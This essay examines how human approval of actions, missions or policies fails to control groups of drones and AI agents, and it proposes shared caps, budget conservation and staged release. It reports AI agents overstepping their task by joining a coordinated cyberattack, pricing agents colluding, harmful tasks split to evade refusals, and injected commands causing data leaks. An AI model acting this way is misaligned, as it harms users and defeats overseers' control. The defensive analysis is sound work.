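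The strike also came up in Washington's wider debate about human approval. On 16 September, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance. She argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Her testimony is expert opinion and does not explain what happened at Minab. If the reports are right, the commanders did have one useful piece of information, the warning about the file's age, and chose to go ahead.

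### How many drones one approval covers

People usually count how many drones one operator can direct, which is different from how many strikes one approval covers. In a 2021 trial for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one operator directed 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones, according to the contractor Raytheon. The drones were unarmed, so the trial shows that one person can command a large group but provides no evidence about approving its strikes. If the operator still makes the final call on each target, as with Anduril's Altius, adding drones does not make each approval cover more strikes.

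In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal described a broader approval in Ukraine. Soldiers using software from the company Swarmer chose a target area, and the drones worked out among themselves when each would strike. A group usually had three drones, one for reconnaissance and two carrying small bombs, so one choice of target area normally covered an attack by two armed drones. The largest group used in combat had eight drones. The usual attack was a small mission, since a person had picked the place and the flight was short.

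Ukrainian companies have practical reasons to keep people involved. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), one developer, Matviyuk, estimated that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. The article also repeats Pentagon figures from 2024, when Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old for AI, and they measure how well objects are recognised in images, so they do not explain the school strike, where the reported error was in a database.

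If recognition improves, the pressure to widen each approval will grow. An operator could then send 50 armed drones against a tank formation instead of two. She would still have approved one mission, so counting missions would not show how much more force she had released. Armies that report on drone groups should therefore give the maximum number of strikes per approval along with the number of drones per operator.

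### Why the cases are hard to compare

The cases differ in more than the unit of approval:

| Case | What people authorized | Time to decide | Problem with the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | A standing rule on self-defence, then one shot under it | About a minute | The computer labelled a jet as a missile |
| Vincennes, 1988 | An attack on one aircraft | 3 minutes 40 seconds | The crew misreported correct data |
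| Lavender (alleged, and denied) | Use of the lists, then each person on them | About 20 seconds | Roughly one name in ten was wrong |
| Minab (from unnamed officials) | A strike on one site in a large batch | Unknown | The file was years out of date |

All of these decisions were made with poor information and under pressure to act quickly. The table includes no case in which someone with plenty of time and good information approved the wrong unit, so it isn't evidence that policies fail more often than approvals of single targets, or the reverse.

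The Vincennes case still shows that a responsible person deciding about one target cannot be relied on to catch an error, and the Tornado case shows that a rule is not safe just because experts wrote it in peacetime. But neither case gives a failure rate, which an army needs to choose between the two arrangements.

Another difficulty is that failures get reported and successes mostly do not. When an officer correctly refuses a strike, journalists have no damage to photograph. The results of Patriot's defence against nine missiles are public, which is unusual. Mistakes can also go uncounted, especially where investigators cannot reach the site.

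Cooper told senators that there was one active investigation into civilian casualties from the 13,629 munitions used against Iran, Common Dreams reports. Dividing one by 13,629 gives the number of active investigations per munition, not an error rate. Cooper's staff had reviewed 39 reported incidents and concluded that 38 did not involve American munitions. Anyone else would need the strike records to check that conclusion. Even for Minab, the Pentagon had not ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review by early July, according to Cohen.

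### Records that would separate the causes

An army that wanted to learn which unit of approval works best would have to keep the same record for every proposed strike, including those that people refused or called off:

- the exact permission, including its limits on targets, place, time and number of strikes;
- the age of the intelligence and any warnings that the approver received;
- how long the approver had, how long she took, and how many other requests she handled that day;
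- what the software recommended and whether she changed it;
- what investigators later found at the site.

With enough records, analysts could compare similar strikes that were approved in different ways. For example, among strikes on fixed buildings with intelligence less than a month old and at least ten minutes for review, they could compare those approved individually with those approved as part of a mission. They would also have to account for commanders giving harder targets closer attention.

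Serious errors are rare, so this comparison would take a lot of data. Suppose one approval in 1,000 leads to a wrongful strike under one arrangement and two in 1,000 under another. To detect that difference as reliably as in the proposed experiment on software approvals, analysts would need about 23,500 approvals under each arrangement. The number of munitions Cooper gave for the Iran campaign is well short of that, and the number of approvals may be smaller still, because several munitions may share one.

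Refusals and corrections are more common than disasters, so an army could learn from them sooner. If officers who approve single targets correct the intelligence file in 5% of cases and officers who approve whole missions correct it in 15%, a few hundred records would show the difference. That difference would mean little unless someone also checked whether the corrections were right.

Trainers could separate the causes faster in simulators, by replaying a disguised version of the Vincennes incident to many crews. Some crews would get four minutes and others 20, and some would have the aircraft's altitude on the main screen. Half would decide whether to fire when the aircraft appeared, and half would write a firing rule the day before. Because the aircraft would be the same each time, trainers could trace a difference in how many crews shot it down to the time, the display or the unit of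 approval.

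## Whether approving the parts controls what the group does

A crew in that simulator would judge one aircraft. With a group of agents, an approver can judge every request correctly and still get a combined result she would have refused.

Suppose 60 of the administrator's 400 servers run the online shop, which needs 45 of them to serve its customers. Each of the 20 sub-agents may restart two servers at a time. That is a sensible limit for one agent, because 58 servers stay up. But if all 20 agents restart two shop servers at the same moment, 40 go down and the remaining 20 can't carry the load, even though no agent has exceeded its permission. The shop can survive at most seven agents doing this at once, which leaves 46 servers running.

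### What each approver would have seen

| Unit | What the approver sees | Why it looks safe |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "Restart server 17", one of 40 such requests | The shop can spare one server |
| Mission | A plan for 20 agents, each restarting up to two servers at a time | The plan does not give the total of 40 or the shop's need for 45 |
| Policy | "An agent may restart up to two servers at a time" | The company had five agents when it approved the rule, so at most ten servers could be down |
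| High-consequence actions only | Nothing | An ordinary restart counts as routine |

The person who approves the mission has the best chance of noticing the problem, because she can work out that the total is 40 servers, but she also has to know how many servers the shop needs. Even a plan to update 20 servers at a time would fail if one batch contained more than 15 of the shop's servers.

A shared cap solves the problem directly. A program outside the agents manages 15 slots. An agent must take a slot before it restarts one of the shop's servers, and it returns the slot when that server is answering customers again. If all 15 slots are taken, the agent waits. If a restart takes five minutes, restarting all 60 servers takes four rounds, or 20 minutes, instead of the ten minutes it would take with up to 40 down at once.

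As with the condition about server 113, the program must check for a free slot and assign it in a single step. It should also count servers that are down for other reasons, because three crashed machines plus 15 restarts would leave only 42 running. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines, has a limit of this kind, called a pod disruption budget.

### Why checking one action at a time is not enough

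The limit can be written as a sum. Let xᵢ be 1 if server i is down and 0 if it is up. The shop is safe when:

x₁ + x₂ + … + x₆₀ ≤ 15

Each restart changes one of these numbers. If a check uses only the request and not the state of the other servers, and it permits restarts of 16 different servers, those restarts can overlap and break the limit. Such a check can therefore guarantee the limit only if it permits restarts of at most 15 particular servers, and the other 45 never get the update. A check that also uses the time can let all 60 get the update by giving each set of 15 servers its own hour, as a good mission plan does.

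Some limits don't have this problem. "Never restart a server without a recent backup" applies to each server separately, so checking every action enforces it completely. The problem arises with limits on a total or a combination. Database engineers call one form of it write skew. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes this as a final state that breaks a rule which no participant, acting on its own view, could have broken alone. This is what happened when the two sub-agents each restarted one copy of a customer database.

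Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no list of individually approved agents can accept every safe pair and reject every dangerous one. Their proof uses two senders and two receivers. Sender A sends the word "red" and sender B sends "blue". Receiver A runs a dangerous program if it gets "red", and receiver B does so if it gets "blue". All four are harmless alone. Sender A is also harmless with receiver B, and sender B with receiver A, so a list that accepts every safe pair has to include all four agents. But that list also accepts the dangerous pair of sender A and receiver A.

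Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, reaches a similar result for abilities. If a forbidden outcome needs two abilities and each of two agents has a different one, neither agent can reach it alone, but together they can. Spera grants that security experts have known about such combinations for decades. Of 900 recorded tasks that used several tools, 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more earlier results. This suggests that such dependencies are common, but not that they often cause harm.

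These proofs rule out a guarantee based on the parts alone. They don't show that most groups fail, and they don't rule out checking the group as a whole. Franco and Gershenson show that a group with finite memory can be analysed as one larger agent, but each added agent multiplies the number of joint states. Sixty servers that can each be up or down have more than a billion billion joint states. The shared cap avoids this problem because somebody knew which single number to track.

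### Small effects that add up

The 40 restarts are an example of accumulation, in which individually acceptable effects add up to an unacceptable total. Spending accumulates in the same way. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) cites a catalogue of 63 budget overruns by agent systems in real use.

Harmless-looking parts can also add up to a harmful task. In an experiment that Franco and Gershenson cite, language models refused 88.3% to 96.4% of harmful tasks when they received the whole task. When researchers split the tasks into harmless-looking parts and sent each part to a separate session, the models refused only 5.5% to 16.6%. A reviewer that sees only one sub-agent's work can't see the whole task either.

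One answer is to check each request against what the group has already done. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read confidential documents and to send email outside the company. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let the agent leak the documents. Muruaga's system keeps a history of the session and refuses any action that would complete a banned combination. To test it, Muruaga inserted an attacker's command into the agent's work after its first legitimate action. Between 75% and 100% of the attempts to leak data succeeded without the system, depending on the setting, and none succeeded with it.

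This protection reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agents completed by 8.6 percentage points in one configuration and 13.9 in another. It also works only for combinations that somebody has listed, and only if the system admits requests one at a time. A company would have to approve the list as a policy and, as with any policy, would find it hard to foresee the cases it should cover.

### Copies that make the same mistake

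The earlier calculation of the risk over 50 engagements assumed that one error doesn't make another more likely. This is a poor assumption for 20 copies of one model that read the same files.

Suppose a confusing label gives each sub-agent a 1% chance of mistaking two of the shop's servers for spares and restarting them without taking a slot. The shop goes down only if at least eight sub-agents make this mistake at the same time. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is about one in 90 billion. If the sub-agents are copies and the label misleads either all of them or none, the chance is one in 100. The expected number of mistakes is the same in both cases, so an average error rate from tests of single agents would not reveal the difference.

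A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) makes it possible to calculate how much agreement among copies is worth. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, then N agents provide as much evidence as this many independent ones:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured ρ on questions asking for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Two answers from the same small model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 answers were worth only about 1.1 independent ones. Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so one answer from each of 30 different models would still be worth only about 1.7.

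Larger models show the same pattern. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) asked three different models to decide how real-world questions had turned out. Each was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time, but combining the models raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

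Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, show that when agents share errors, adding voters can't bring the error rate of a majority vote below a certain level. Their model of shared errors predicted the losses of committees drawn from 28 language models better than a model that assumed independent errors.

Giving each copy of a model different information only partly stops the copies from being wrong together. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) had three copies of one model interpret a teammate in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. All three were wrong at once far more often than they would have been if their errors were independent, and the transcript they shared explained only part of this. So an administrator should not be reassured when 20 sub-agents built on one model all report that a restart is safe.

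### Agents that react to each other

Groups can also go wrong because their agents respond to one another. The best-known case is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which American market regulators described in a joint report that September. A fund company's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts on an American share index, worth about $4.1 billion in total. It sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

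The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points during the day before recovering most of the loss. Economists still dispute how much the fund's program contributed. The case is relevant to approval because somebody had given the program a limit. That limit was relative to everyone else's activity, so it loosened just when a stricter one was needed.

In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs weren't told to cooperate and couldn't communicate, but they learned to keep prices high. If the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high level. A later study of German petrol stations found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software, so a regulator who examined one station's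 software would have found nothing wrong.

Language models can do this as well. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) set up simulated sellers that put a high value on future profits, and compared their prices with the competitive level, where no seller could gain by changing its price alone:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 22% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 11% |
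| 5 | 3% |

The effect was strong with three sellers, but a test with five would have missed nearly all of it. The cooperation also broke down when a language model faced one of the simpler learning programs, which could not interpret its pricing signals. Diversity among the agents therefore helps much more here than in a vote. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) compares three remedies: different instructions for the agents, expected legal damages that reduce their profits, and an extra participant in the market. The last two act on the market, and approving individual prices could not replace them.

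*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer parallel to the server update. Two agents had separate jobs on a live group of servers. Agent A had to find and repair every service running a faulty software version. Agent B had to prepare a "canary", a trial copy of one service that would later take a small share of real traffic. A listed the services before the canary existed. At 4.5 seconds, B read the faulty version number, and at 6.1 seconds it built the canary from it. A repaired the original service at 8.2 seconds. Both agents reported success, but the canary due to receive real traffic still had the faulty version.

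If either agent had finished before the other started, the canary would have had the right version. Giving the agents separate things to change didn't prevent the error. A changed only existing services, and B only created a new one. An approver could have examined both jobs and every command in them without finding anything improper.

Lyu and colleagues then tested ten workloads designed to make agents conflict. Agents without coordination produced a correct result in only 13% of trials. Locking each item that an agent used was safer, but the agents blocked one another so often that working in parallel saved almost no time. CoAgent instead notifies an agent when something it has read changes, and the agent repairs the affected steps. Its correctness was within 5% of that achieved by running the agents one at a time, and it was 1.4 times as fast. Its main weakness is that it relies on the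 agent's judgement, and in 5% of trials a notified agent misjudged whether the change mattered.

Even four agents can interfere badly with each other. In a small test in *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to one shared item, and at least one agent's work disappeared without warning in all 20 trials. In programming, *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that completed 63.3% of tasks when each agent had its own copy of the files and checks ran before the copies were combined. Without separate copies, it completed 55.5%, slightly less than a single agent's 57.2%.

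Agents can also spread bad behaviour by messaging each other. Franco and Gershenson recount an incident in which one agent opened a message board without permission, and about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Around 90% of the agents active on the board joined a cyberattack they coordinated through it, although they had identified the activity as outside their task. If the account is right, testing each agent alone would not have shown what the messages led it to do.

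### Whether a commander can predict a swarm

Drone swarms are designed to depend on interaction. In Longo's definition, each drone follows fairly simple local rules, and the group's complex behaviour comes from their combination. The ICRC argues that this can make a swarm unlawful. A user could predict a complex swarm's behaviour only as a set of probabilities, which would depend on the conditions she expected it to meet. The ICRC doubts that a commander could then reasonably anticipate the swarm's effects. It concludes that complex swarms that rely on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature, so they would be banned outright rather than only restricted in use.

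A defender of swarms could reply that commanders already use weapons whose effects they know only as probabilities. Nobody can say exactly where an artillery shell will land, but testers have measured how widely shells scatter. Developers could test a swarm in the same way and set hard limits on it. If eight drones carry two bombs each, can't leave a valley and disarm themselves after an hour, the worst case is 16 explosions in that valley within the hour, whatever behaviour emerges.

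This reply is convincing about the amount of force but not about the choice of targets. All 16 bombs could hit the same farmhouse, so the commander would still need a valley without civilians.

The comparison with artillery also has a weakness. A test range can reproduce the wind's effect on a shell, but an enemy can study a swarm and deliberately provoke behaviour that no test included. The ICRC mentions unforeseen interactions with other weapons, including the enemy's, as one reason autonomous weapons are less reliable in war. Simulation of the kind Devitt recommends would still be useful, particularly for finding the group size at which behaviour changes, but testing eight drones gives a commander little basis for approving 50.

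### Dividing permissions and budgets

Permissions must narrow as agents delegate work. In Muruaga's scheme, a sub-agent gets only the permissions that its parent holds and its own role description includes. It also inherits all of its parent's bans and may receive more. Suppose the orchestrator may update 400 servers but may not delete databases. A sub-agent whose role covers the shop may then update only the shop's 60 servers, and it may not delete databases either.

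Narrowing is not enough for anything the agents use up. Suppose the orchestrator may spend $500 on extra computing power and gives each of its 20 sub-agents a limit of $500. No child has more than its parent, but together they can spend $10,000. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) states the missing condition, which must hold at every level:

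parent's own spending + sum of the children's budgets ≤ parent's budget

A program can check this before any agent starts. Retries must count against the same budget, or an agent that fails repeatedly could exceed it.

*Agent Contracts* (2026) suggests reserving 10% to 15% of the budget for unexpected costs and dividing the rest equally when nobody knows which jobs are hardest. If 10% is reserved and the orchestrator spends nothing, each of the 20 sub-agents gets $22.50. When a sub-agent finishes, its unused money goes back into a common pool.

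The 15 restart slots are harder to divide, since 20 agents can't have one each. The administrator could give slots to 15 agents and leave five idle, or let all 20 draw from a pool. A pool wastes less, but the agents must be able to reach it. Zhu and Wang prove that if agents may lose contact with one another, they can safely keep drawing only on shares assigned exclusively to them beforehand. An orchestrator on a reliable company network can therefore use a pool, while drones that are likely to be jammed need fixed shares.

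A group of agents can exceed its budget even when the budget was divided correctly. Zhu and Wang describe a parent agent that may make two payments and allots one to each of two workers. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends its own, but the reply gets lost. After a while the parent assumes that A has failed and gives A's allowance to B, which makes another payment. Then A's original payment goes through, bringing the total to three.

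Their remedy is to keep the money reserved until the payment service confirms what happened, because a delay does not prove that a payment failed. But some money may then stay locked up for good. The same rule suits the restart slots. If a server stops responding, its slot should stay taken until somebody knows the server is working.

### Checks when one agent hands work to another

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode checks a delegated task twice, once when an agent hands it to a sub-agent and again when the sub-agent finishes. At the first check, an automated reviewer can refuse the task. This check is needed because the sub-agent receives the delegating agent's instruction as though a user had written it, so a reviewer that watched only the sub-agent would treat the task as authorized. At the second check, the reviewer goes through everything the sub-agent did, in case a malicious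 web page changed its behavior. This check can only attach a warning to the results.

Both checks make it harder for a sub-agent to do something the user never wanted, but neither is designed to add up what several sub-agents may do at once. Twenty requests to "restart two of the shop's servers" could each pass the first check, and the shop would be offline by the time the second check took place.

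A hand-off can also lose information. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents pass structured forms instead of free text. In their example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. If the chatbot passes the request on as a sentence, the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive and books a business-class flight from the wrong city. With a form, the booking agent sees that the departure airport and cabin class are blank and asks for them. A form for the server job could have required the sender to state the service affected and how many of its servers may be down.

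A limit can disappear more gradually, as agents summarise their instructions for one another. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this constraint drift. The limit may still appear in the first instruction and the final report but no longer restrict the action that matters. The paper proposes a signed record of the limits, which every sub-agent inherits and the system checks before any critical action. An approved limit of 15 would still apply three hand-offs later, even if a summary had left it out.

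### Limits on the whole group

A shared cap limits how much can be in effect at once, such as how many servers are down, while a rate limit controls how fast actions happen. If the group may start three restarts a minute and each takes five minutes, about 15 servers are down at any time. But if a busy network slows each restart to ten minutes, the same rate puts 30 down and the shop fails. A rate limit is more useful for slowing a runaway process until a person can react. It should be a fixed number, because a limit set as a share of the group's total activity rises with that activity, as it did in the flash crash.

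Staged release helps catch mistakes that the agents share. The agents update one server, then five, then 15 at a time, and wait after each stage. If a bad instruction misleads all 20 copies in the same way, the problem will probably show up on the first server. Staged release is less likely to catch faults that take hours to appear, unless the waits are long enough, or interactions that start only when many agents are working.

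A stop has to reach every agent, including sub-agents the administrator doesn't know about. Sending each one a message is unreliable, so the gateway that carries out their commands should refuse everything issued under the old permission. At 600 actions an hour, a stop that takes 30 seconds to work lets through about five actions. The stop can't recall commands that have already gone out, and it may leave servers switched off halfway through an update. With the shared cap, at most 15 of the shop's servers would be in that state, so the administrator could use the stop without taking the shop offline.

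The flash crash offers some evidence that a stop can help but has limits. The futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, and prices there began to recover soon afterwards. The pause did not cover the markets for individual shares, where some trades then went through at a cent and others at $100,000.

These remedies belong to different units of approval:

| Remedy | Where a person approves it | A test of whether it works |
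|---|---|---|
| Shared cap | A policy requires the cap, and each mission sets the number | Send 20 requests at once, cut connections during restarts, and see whether more than 15 servers ever go down |
| Rate limit | Policy | Double the time each restart takes and count the servers that are down |
| Staged release | Mission | Plant faults in the update, some of them slow to appear, and count the servers each one reaches |
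| Stop for every agent | A policy sets the automatic triggers, and a person can use it during any mission | Trigger it in the middle of an update and count later actions, including those of sub-agents |

Action-level approval is missing from the second column because no single request contains the group's limit. The system still has to enforce each limit whenever an agent tries to act. An administrator who approves every restart could apply the cap if her screen showed an accurate count of the servers down, but an automatic counter could do the same work.

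The company should repeat these tests with different numbers of agents, perhaps two, eight, 20 and 50, and with both copies of one model and mixtures of different models. It should also repeat them whenever it adds agents. The rule that let each agent restart two servers was safe when the company approved it, but the same rule became dangerous when the company added the eighth agent.
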